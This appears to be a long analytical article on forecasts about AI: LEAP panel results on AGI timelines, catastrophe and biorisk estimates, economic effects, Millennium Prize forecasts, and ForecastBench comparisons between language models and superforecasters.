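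Later waves covered robotics, the economy, security and geopolitics. The fifth included a question about when AI would forecast better than superforecasters, which Good Judgment discusses in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, FRI asked about AGI, which it defined as a commercial AI system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. FRI asked whether most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, so that it would not have to judge this itself.

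The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave this an 80% chance. Participants then estimated when it would happen, assuming that it does. The experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* summarises this as a median forecast of AGI by 2050, which makes it sound sooner than the answers imply. The date applies only if AGI arrives this century, and the median forecast for that is 80%, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly half of that, or 40%. The overall chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine medians of separate answers. Later in 2026, the Metaculus median for general AI was November 2030, even though its criteria include robotic skills. Different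 criteria are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 20 years, so the two groups probably disagree about how fast AI will improve.

### How views moved in nine months

The eighth wave also repeated the Technological Richter Scale question from the first, giving FRI its first direct measure of how panellists' views had changed. These are the average levels expected for 2040, among people who answered both times:

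| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts and closed about half the gap between the two groups. The share of experts who thought level 8 was the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often chose level 7 in the first wave, but by the eighth they most often chose level 8 (43%).

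Some participants moved in opposite directions, which the averages don't show. While 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. Two separate surveys would have provided only the averages, and the change would have looked like a small shift that everyone shared. Some of the movement may be noise, since people who give rough answers will not repeat them exactly nine months later.

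In the first wave, experts gave AI an average chance of 32% of reaching level 9 or 10. In the eighth, they gave it 35%, a small change compared with the disagreement among them. Nine months of unexpectedly fast progress on coding and mathematics benchmarks hardly changed how likely they thought AI was to matter as much as agriculture. This makes sense if they already expected AI to do well on tests and doubted that high scores would transform society. In the 2022 tournament, arguments and news about AI also barely changed anyone's long-run forecasts.

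### Catastrophes and other harms

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held the ninth wave, on risks, in May and June 2026 and reported the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. FRI first asked about a moderately large disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, compared with 35% among the public. They most often expected such a disaster to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

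The forecasts for a global catastrophe were much lower. As in the 2022 tournament, this meant roughly the death of a tenth of humanity within five years. Participants gave the chance that AI would cause one, supposing that AI progress up to 2030 is either slow or rapid. These are the experts' medians:

| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
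| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by about 12 for 2030 and by five for the later dates. Both optimists and pessimists argued that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed more about whether a disaster could grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt strict new rules first.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts gave an AI catastrophe a 0.3% chance by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050 when they were not asked to assume a particular scenario. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament had given 0.35% and 5% for a very similar event. LEAP's experts come from more professions, and fewer of them have ties to effective altruism, so the lower figure for 2050 is weak evidence that anyone has become less worried. It suggests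 that the 2022 estimates depended partly on whom FRI recruited.

In the ninth wave, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. FRI decided that this did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

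The median expert also gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress were rapid. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected losses of $46 billion in 2031 with slow AI progress and $70 billion with rapid progress.

### Expected benefits

The tenth wave, in June and July 2026, applied the same approach to the benefits of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* compares the experts' median forecasts for the two scenarios. In 2050, tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria would kill 1.65 million people if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid, down from about 2.5 million in 2023. US life expectancy, now 79, would reach 85 by 2100 with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress.

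Participants did not expect these gains to make people much more satisfied with their lives. Average life satisfaction worldwide was 5.44 on a 0-to-10 scale in 2025, and no group's median forecast was above 6.1 in either scenario. Many participants pointed out that the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic had hardly changed the average.

As with other conditional forecasts, the differences between the scenarios are not purely the effect of AI, because a world with rapid AI progress may also be richer or have weaker regulation.

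### The Millennium Prize forecast

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution to each of seven famous problems. In the second wave, from August to September 2025, FRI asked panelists for the probability that AI would solve one of them, or substantially assist in solving one, by each of three dates. At the time, six were unsolved, and Grigori Perelman had proved the seventh, the Poincaré conjecture, without AI.

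The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that superforecasters, the public and all four kinds of expert gave broadly similar answers, so the disagreement was again within groups. For 2030, a quarter of experts gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less. For 2040, the top tenth gave at least 95% and the bottom tenth gave 10% or less.

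The median expert's forecasts for 2027 and 2030 were close to a simple extrapolation from history. If solutions arrive at random at a rate of one every 25 years, the chance that anyone finds at least one, with or without AI, is about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. The forecasts for 2027 and 2030 were therefore what one would expect from someone who thought AI would be involved in any solution but would not make one arrive sooner.

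Experts with high forecasts cited AI's gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a January 2025 remark by Google DeepMind's chief executive that the company was close to solving a Millennium problem. Sceptics replied that a gifted student can solve an Olympiad problem in an afternoon using known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Several doubted that language models could ever produce the new concepts required.

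AI solved two of the problems within 15 months of the survey. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a proof, produced by an internal AI system, that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) includes a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. On 20 November, the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with the company's AI model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math's greatest riddle* (2026). Independent checks in Lean had confirmed it by 25 November, according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026).

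The sceptics were wrong about what AI could do, but the 2027 question could still resolve "no" under FRI's criteria. It will do so unless there are credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute that a solution was found by AI, or by people who testify that AI helped them substantially. For a joint effort, most of a panel of five specialists must then agree that AI's contribution was original and important, and that people probably could not have made it without AI.

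The Clay Mathematics Institute has welcomed both results but has not formally accepted either. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) calls the problem "apparently" settled. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) describes the announcement of a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis as "a moment of enormous historic significance". The update also defends the slow pace of the institute's evaluation and looks forward to a "rigorous human understanding" of the proof, which runs to 17 million lines of Lean.

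On a loose reading of FRI's criteria, these statements are already credible reports of a solution, and FRI would only need to settle AI's role. That should be easy for Navier–Stokes, which an AI system solved, and the panel could decide the Riemann case. On a strict reading, the Clay Mathematics Institute must first say that it accepts a proof, and it has until the end of 2027 to do so for the earliest question. The criteria do not require the institute to award the prize, which it cannot do for either proof before late 2028 because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award.

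The choice of reading makes a large difference to the median expert's Brier scores:

| Deadline | Median forecast | Score if "yes" | Score if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| End of 2030 | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| End of 2040 | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

Many experts with low forecasts had said that the two-year rule made the earlier dates almost impossible. They were partly forecasting how the Clay Mathematics Institute would behave, so a good score for 2027 would not show that they had judged AI's mathematical ability well. The forecasts for 2030 are a better test because the institute will have had more time to decide. If it accepts either proof by then, the quarter of experts who gave at least 50% will score 0.25 or better.

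### Accuracy so far

Most LEAP questions have deadlines in 2027 or later, but the early evidence suggests that forecasters underestimated AI's abilities. In the first wave, the median expert expected the best FrontierMath score to reach 31% by the end of 2025, and the public expected 27%. The actual score was 40.7%, according to the result AI Digest used for its own survey. That was higher than the central forecasts of at least three-quarters of LEAP's experts. AI Digest's respondents came much closer, partly by luck, though they made their forecasts about half a year earlier.

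The experts' forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, was further off. In the fourth wave, the median expert expected the best score on its hardest problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, almost five years early. A reader of FRI's summary pointed out that the test had only 15 such problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, which was a real improvement, but the small number of problems made it look dramatic.

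In the eighth wave, FRI asked about METR's measure of the longest software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. Within three weeks of the survey's opening, the record had made more than 80% of the rise that the median expert expected by the end of the year.

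These results probably exaggerate the panel's bias. A forecast of slow progress can be proved wrong long before its deadline, as soon as an AI system beats the predicted score, but a forecast of fast progress can be proved wrong only when the deadline passes. An early count will therefore include more forecasts that were too slow than too fast, even if the panel is unbiased. The FrontierMath forecast doesn't have this problem because its deadline has passed, and it was still too low. The 2022 tournament's forecasts for MATH and MMLU were also too low, so some bias on benchmarks is likely. There is no similar evidence yet on adoption or social effects.

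### Identifying the best forecasters

In its summary of the fourth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute said it was keen to find the panellists who had been most accurate on questions such as LiveCodeBench Pro and see what they believed about other topics. LEAP is better suited to this than the 2022 tournament because it asks the same people roughly 60 questions a year, all on AI or its effects and many with early deadlines.

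Separating skill from luck takes about 100 independent questions, but faster AI progress would affect many of LEAP's questions at once. If forecasters' errors on different questions have a correlation of 0.2, which is only a guess, 100 questions contain as much information as about five independent ones. After a year in which AI progresses faster than most panellists forecast, the most accurate may just be those who always expected fast progress. They might have understood AI better or held one optimistic belief that turned out to be right.

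A shortage of panellists who expect transformative change would make this harder still. LEAP does not publish a count of them, but its results suggest that they are a small minority. In the third wave, only a quarter of experts expected white-collar jobs to fall by 4% or more by 2030, and a 4% fall would be far from the mass unemployment that some company leaders predicted. In the tenth wave, even assuming rapid AI progress by 2030, the median expert expected annual economic growth of 5% in advanced economies in 2050 and gave only a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. Employees of the leading labs were also less likely than other experts to join the panel.

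The panel has few people who expect transformative change, so one or two unusually good or bad forecasters could determine how accurate that whole group appears. Their views also have almost no effect on a median. If three of 100 experts raise their forecasts from 50% to 99%, a median of 20% does not change. FRI could recruit more people who expect transformative change and report their scores separately, without giving them extra weight in the overall expert results.

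## Expert panels on AI-enabled biological risk and on AI's economic effects

LEAP covers many subjects briefly. FRI has also run two studies that each cover one subject at much greater length. One is about whether AI could make a human-caused epidemic more likely, and the other is about how AI might affect the US economy. Both relied on conditional forecasts of what would happen if AI reached a given level of ability.

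### The risk of a human-caused epidemic

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025. It asked them for the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 59% of the experts knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate.

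The median expert gave a 0.3% annual chance of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people. The participants then considered 13 scenarios in which AI had shown some biological skill by early 2026. In several of them, the experts' median rose to 1.5%, which amounts to at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. One of these scenarios was AI matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at solving problems that arise in laboratory work. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

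As with other conditional forecasts, some of that increase may have nothing to do with the condition itself. The median respondent did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, so if it did so by early 2026, it would probably have advanced in other dangerous ways too. The baseline also suggests that respondents thought such a world unlikely. If the risk is 1.5% in that world and 0.3% overall, the chance of being in that world can be at most 20%. (This is approximate, because the figures are medians of separate answers.)

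AI passed the threshold within months of the survey. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the test, while virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. FRI and SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, then compared o3 with teams of virologists and found that it matched the best team. The result dates from April 2025, so the median forecast was more than five years too late. Participants in FRI's tournament and in LEAP had also underestimated how well AI would do on tests.

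*TIME* combined the two findings under the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". The headline goes further than the forecasts, which were for 2028 and which the experts made before they knew about o3. An expert who learns that AI passed the test five years early might decide that the danger has arrived early, or that the test was easier than it looked and is a poor guide to the danger. FRI told *TIME* that it planned to survey the same experts again to see whether their estimates had risen.

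### How much safeguards would help

The study also asked about a more direct kind of help, in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make a virus in a laboratory. These are the median expert's estimates of the yearly risk:

| Assumption | Risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and on synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

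The safeguards on AI would require companies to keep the weights of the most advanced models private, so that outsiders could not copy and alter them. Companies would also have to protect the models against "jailbreaks", which are prompts that bypass a model's safety rules. The safeguards on DNA would be laws in the major economies requiring companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Together, the two sets of safeguards would remove about 90% of the added risk.

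The exact figures deserve little weight. The median estimate was slightly lower for AI that enables half of non-experts to make a virus than for AI that does well on a test, even though the first is much closer to an actual attack. The experts may have been unable to distinguish 1.25% from 1.5%. The fall to 0.4% is large enough to be more meaningful, and the superforecasters also expected safeguards to reduce the risk substantially.

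However, the 0.4% figure depends on rules that the United States does not have. Harvard's Belfer Center notes that US screening rules do not bind all private DNA companies and that no comprehensive federal system sets security standards for model weights. In *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, Teran (2026) calls a bill introduced that spring the first serious bipartisan attempt to make DNA screening mandatory.

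### A laboratory trial changes some minds

A later experiment tested whether AI helps novices in practice. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either the internet alone or the internet and several language models from mid-2025. Some of the models had their biosecurity safeguards removed. After eight weeks, 6.6% of the internet-only group and 5.2% of the group with AI had completed all three core laboratory tasks. The difference was not statistically significant.

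FRI had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict these results. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report their median forecasts:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

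The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The superforecasters came closest to the actual result, but none of the differences between groups was statistically significant. A single trial with a low success rate also favours anyone who tends to give low numbers.

The percentages correspond to five successes among 76 people and four among 77. With so few successes, the results cannot rule out a modest benefit from AI, but the gain of around 15 percentage points that forecasters expected would probably have been visible. This panel therefore overestimated how much AI would help people with no laboratory experience, whereas the earlier panel had underestimated AI on a test of laboratory knowledge.

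The forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Before they learned the trial's results, their median estimate was 0.3%, but a quarter of them gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more.

By then AI had already matched the best virology team. If the 2025 study's conditional forecasts accurately predicted how experts would react, this median should have been closer to 1.5%, especially since the new question covered more kinds of disaster. Parry and colleagues do not present their survey as the promised follow-up with the original experts, so the difference may reflect who answered. Still, the difference is a reason to doubt that experts' estimates rose fivefold when AI matched the team.

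Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The spread of estimates also narrowed considerably, but the forecasters had seen each other's answers as well as the results, so the results may not fully explain the narrowing. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best gave slightly lower estimates than the rest, with a median of 0.18% before the results and 0.10% after.

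A trial that found a large benefit from AI would have had the opposite effect. If a repeat in 2026 had 25% of the AI group succeeding and 5% of the other group, the median estimate of outbreak risk would be 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%, close to the 2025 study's estimate of 1.25% if AI enables half of non-experts to make a virus. The forecasters did not expect results like these soon. Their median forecast was that 7% of people with AI would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

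### Four views of the US economy

Open Philanthropy funded the economic study, which FRI conducted with researchers at institutions including the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Yale, Stanford and the University of Pennsylvania. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) reports answers from 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average to complete.

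Only about 3% of the 4,866 experts contacted completed the survey. The economists who did were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited. The researchers invited every economics Nobel laureate and other famous economists, but only two of them are in the final sample. Reweighting the economists' answers by experience and continent made little difference to the results.

Participants considered three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030. AI counted as able to do a task only if it could do it as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not businesses had adopted AI for that task.

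| Scenario | Freelance programming | Robots | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of jobs that take a person a day | Unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% |
| Moderate | Almost all jobs that take five days | Do dishes as fast as people | 47.4% |
| Rapid | Better than any freelancer | Help in any home or factory | 14.0% |

Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario a 12.6% chance, and the public gave it 18.1%. Each pair of figures in the next table shows a group's median forecasts for 2050, first all things considered and then if progress is rapid by 2030.

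| US measure | Recent value | Economists | AI specialists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth in output | 2.4% | 2.5%, 3.5% | 3.0%, 5.3% | 2.5%, 4.0% | 2.8%, 4.5% |
| Annual growth in productivity | 1.0% | 1.5%, 2.5% | 1.7%, 2.5% | 1.0%, 2.2% | 1.3%, 2.5% |
| Adults working or seeking work | 62.6% | 58.3%, 55.0% | 60.0%, 54.0% | 58.2%, 54.6% | 60.0%, 57.7% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 75.0%, 80.0% | 75.0%, 80.0% | 74.5%, 75.0% | 75.0%, 80.0% |

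(Productivity here is total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra workers and equipment do not explain.)

Growth of 2.5% for 2025–2029 is higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected. Because small differences in growth compound, the US economy would be about 25% larger by 2050 with the growth rates economists forecast under rapid AI progress than with their overall forecasts. Still, no group's median was close to the 30% annual growth that some writers think advanced AI could produce.

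Economists gave several reasons for expecting modest growth even from very capable AI. The most common was that businesses take decades to reorganise around a new technology, as they did with electricity. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the survey's prominent display of historical data may also have drawn forecasts towards it.

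The fall in the share of adults in the labour force is partly demographic. Economists expected the share to be 59.2% in 2050 with slow AI progress, 4.2 points higher than with rapid progress. Applied to about 270 million Americans aged 16 and over, that difference is about 11 million people, which the researchers round to 10 million lost jobs. They caution that the two scenarios would differ in more than AI. Most of those people would have stopped looking for work, so the unemployment rate would hardly change. The economists' median unemployment rate for 2050 was 6% with rapid progress and 5% overall. The AI specialists expected 8% with rapid progress.

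Economists thought typical households would gain too, but less than the rich. They expected median household income, about $81,000 in 2023, to reach $93,000 in 2050 after inflation, or $100,000 with rapid AI progress. They also expected workers' share of national income to fall from 55% to 50%, or to 45% with rapid progress.

### Similar forecasts, different policies

Participants also said whether they supported several policies. These are the shares in favour:

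| Policy | Economists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining for displaced workers | 71.8% | 76.3% | 78.5% |
| More generous unemployment insurance | 62.3% | 63.2% | 64.0% |
| Basic income of $1,000 a month | 37.4% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| Tax on heavy electricity use by AI | 30.5% | 44.7% | 55.2% |
| Guaranteed job for anyone who wants one | 13.7% | 28.9% | 57.1% |

The public was four times as likely as economists to support a job guarantee, although the two groups' economic forecasts were similar. Economists expected the job guarantee to increase the labour force more than any other policy in the survey. They expected more generous unemployment insurance to have no effect on growth or the size of the labour force, yet most of them supported it. Better forecasts would therefore resolve little of this disagreement, which seems to depend more on values, costs and views about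 the role of government.

### Where economists' disagreement comes from

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI and growth mostly disagree about how capable AI will become, not about what a given level of capability would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues tested this with a variance decomposition. As in LEAP, they split the spread of forecasts into individual uncertainty and disagreement. They then split the disagreement into a part about AI's capabilities and a part about the economic effects of those capabilities.

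Suppose Dana gives rapid AI progress a 30% chance and Lee gives it 10%. If it happens, Dana expects economic growth of 5% and Lee expects 3%. If it doesn't, both expect 2%. Their overall forecasts are 2.9% and 2.1%. Dana's is higher because she thinks rapid progress is more likely and expects it to raise growth more.

The first is capability, which we can isolate by giving both people the same growth forecasts but letting them keep their own probabilities. The shared forecast for rapid progress is 4.5%, a weighted average in which Dana's forecast counts three times as much as Lee's because Dana thinks rapid progress is three times as likely. Dana's overall forecast is then 0.3 × 4.5 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.75%, and Lee's is 2.25%. Each is 0.25 percentage points from their average, so the variance is 0.25², or 0.0625.

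The other source of disagreement is AI's economic effects. To isolate this source, suppose both people know which scenario has come true. If progress is rapid, their forecasts of 5% and 3% have a variance of 0.75 around the shared 4.5%. If it isn't, their forecasts are the same. The average probability of rapid progress is 20%, so economic effects contribute 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 of the total disagreement of 0.2125, or 71%. Capability accounts for the other 29%.

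The full method also counts each person's own uncertainty, both about which scenario will happen and about what growth would be in it. These are the results for the economists:

| Forecast | Own uncertainty | Disagreement about effects | Disagreement about capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 2030 | 83.6% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| Growth, 2050 | 80.3% | 19.4% | 0.3% |
| Labour force, 2030 | 88.2% | 11.6% | 0.2% |
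| Labour force, 2050 | 60.2% | 39.7% | 0.2% |
| Wealth of the richest tenth, 2030 | 85.7% | 13.8% | 0.5% |
| Wealth of the richest tenth, 2050 | 80.8% | 19.0% | 0.1% |

Most of the spread in the economists' forecasts comes from the uncertainty each economist reports, rather than from disagreement between them. About 98% of their disagreement about growth in 2030 is over AI's economic effects, and only 2% is over how capable AI will be. The AI specialists, superforecasters and public show the same pattern.

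The 98% figure is probably too high, mainly because of timing. The 2030 growth forecast is an average for 2025–2029, but the scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030. Even someone who thinks very capable AI would transform the economy has little reason to expect much of that change to show up in the average, so disagreement about capability can hardly affect the forecast. For the 2050 forecasts, the method counts some disagreement about capability as disagreement about effects. This would happen if one economist expected AI to stall after 2030 and another expected 20 more years of rapid gains.

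The method also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, because participants gave full ranges only for rapid progress and for their overall forecasts. Economists disagreed widely about how likely the slow scenario was, with a quarter putting it at 17% or less and another quarter at 60% or more. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that separating the two scenarios would raise the share of disagreement about 2030 growth that comes from differing views on AI capability from 2% to about 10%. Differing views on AI's economic effects would still account for far more.

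Karger and colleagues also consider whether participants interpreted the same scenario differently. They think this mattered little, because most participants who departed from the scenario descriptions did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. They acknowledge that their sample may have missed people with the most extreme views about AI. Adding people who expect explosive growth would make differences over capability account for more of the disagreement, because that part of the variance rises with the square of the difference in growth between scenarios. Cunningham could therefore be right about the public debate even if most economists in this survey disagree mainly about AI's effects.

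LEAP ran a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. Its economists gave rapid progress a median chance of 20%, twice the figure in the main study, but their median growth forecast for 2030 was 2.5% in both. This fits the finding that views about capability have little influence on economists' forecasts, although the timing problem applies here too.

### Experts and superforecasters compared

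In the 2025 biological study, experts and superforecasters started from similar estimates and raised them by similar amounts. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters generally gave lower estimates of catastrophic biological risk than the specialists did, as Williams reported in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. But a catastrophe in the tournament meant the death of a tenth of humanity, a much larger event than the one in the 2025 study. The two groups may find it easier to agree about disasters that are closer to historical experience. They also gave similar forecasts in LEAP for AI disasters with at least 50 deaths.

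Superforecasters and economists gave the same median forecast for economic growth and almost the same one for the labour force. They differed more about how much AI would be used at work. In a scenario of rapid AI progress, the median economist expected generative AI to assist with 62% of work hours in 2050, while the median superforecaster expected 33%. Yet the superforecasters expected slightly faster growth in that scenario, so they were not simply more sceptical about AI's economic value.

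Assuming a particular level of AI capability did not reliably reduce disagreement among forecasters. The middle half of the economists' overall forecasts for growth in 2030 spanned 1.0 percentage points. This range was narrower when they assumed slow (0.7 points) or moderate (0.8) AI progress, but wider when they assumed rapid progress (1.6). The largest difference between the groups' median forecasts for growth in 2050 also rose, from 0.5 points overall to 1.8 with rapid progress, mainly because the AI specialists expected much larger effects. For productivity, however, the largest difference fell from 0.7 points to 0.3.

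The laboratory trial did narrow the range of estimates, but the forecasters were responding to an actual result instead of an imagined one. The trial also measured what AI enabled people to do, which is closer to the source of the economists' disagreement than a benchmark score is. A comparable economic study would measure how much a capable AI system raises output in real businesses.

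## AI systems as forecasters

Human forecasts are slow and expensive. If all 339 of LEAP's experts completed every survey, FRI would owe them about $680,000 a year. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post based partly on conversations with FRI staff, estimates that a superforecaster team costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to forecast one problem. An AI system can answer hundreds of questions in a day. If it is as accurate as skilled people, forecasts on almost any subject become cheap and human panels lose part of their purpose, though they would still be needed to find out what experts believe.

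Open Philanthropy, which helped pay for LEAP, also gave FRI and Metaculus grants to test language models as forecasters. The grants probably supported the two main testing projects, ForecastBench and FutureEval.

### ForecastBench

Early tests of AI forecasting used events that had already happened, so a model might have read about them during training or found the answer through a search tool. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one AI system scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111 on such questions, but its developers acknowledged that some later information had leaked into its search results. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that avoids this problem by asking only about events whose outcome nobody yet knows.

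Every two weeks, software assembles a new set of yes/no questions. It generates half of them, called "dataset questions", from regularly updated statistics. One example is whether the Philippines will have more riots in a certain month than its recent average. Deadlines for these questions range from seven days to ten years. The software takes the other half, called "market questions", from Metaculus, two prediction markets and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. These include whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030.

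In mid-2024, FRI had superforecasters and members of the public answer 200 of the questions. The superforecasters' median forecast was more accurate than every AI model's (*p* < 0.001), and the best models were about as accurate as the public's median forecast.

FRI has not surveyed superforecasters for the benchmark since, so newer models have answered none of the same questions as they did. To compare the two groups, FRI adjusts each Brier score for the difficulty of the question. A forecaster who averages 0.15 on questions where 0.20 is typical ranks above one who averages 0.10 on questions where 0.08 is typical, even though the second has the better raw score. FRI measures the difficulty of market questions by the market's own Brier score. For dataset questions, it uses a statistical model that estimates difficulty and skill together. The comparison between a new model and the superforecasters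 therefore depends on older models that share questions with each, and it becomes less reliable as more models are needed to link them.

### From a clear gap to likely parity

In October 2025, superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, and the best AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The median public forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) estimated that the best models were improving by about 0.016 points a year and would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

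They also found that GPT-4.5 was mostly copying market prices. ForecastBench shows some entrants the market price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. In 26 of 122 cases it submitted the exact price. Markets are accurate, so copying them gets a good score, but that score is a poor measure of the model's own judgment.

By then FRI had invited outside teams to enter systems that used search tools, several models working together or any other aid. By January 2026 two of these entries were 0.017 points behind the superforecasters. One came from Elon Musk's company xAI, which averaged eight forecasts from a single model. The other, from the start-up Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for news and combines forecasts from several models. If the result differs greatly from the market price, another model reviews it. Bastani,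 Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, report that this review improved Cassi's score by almost 0.01 points, more than half the size of its remaining gap with the superforecasters.

In July 2026 FRI judged that several systems had probably caught up. The evidence, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, is a set of one-sided significance tests:

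| System | *p*-value |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI | 0.41 |
| xAI (two entries) | 0.16 and 0.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 |

If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would give the superforecasters a lead at least this large 41% of the time. A *p*-value this high means that the data do not show a difference, but they do not rule one out either. The superforecasters are still more likely than not to be better than DeepMind's entry. Cassi's result is the most convincing of the four, but it is also the best of several hundred entries, and the top entry has usually benefited from luck.

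Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. In April, the best AI system's Brier score on these questions was 0.059 and the superforecasters' was 0.039, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. Closing that gap took three months, when it would have taken about 16 at the pace Bastani and colleagues had measured on these questions. FRI described the improvements to Cassi's system since January as incremental, so luck or better use of market prices may explain part of the jump.

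A later reanalysis, *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), gives some support to that suspicion. It compared the forecasts of ForecastBench's entrants with the market prices they had received. After a correction for running 527 tests at once, no entrant clearly beat the price, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Parity on market questions may therefore partly mean that neither the best AI system nor the superforecasters could add much to the information already in the price.

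FRI acknowledged in July that its human baseline was two years old and that the overlapping confidence intervals were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

### FutureEval

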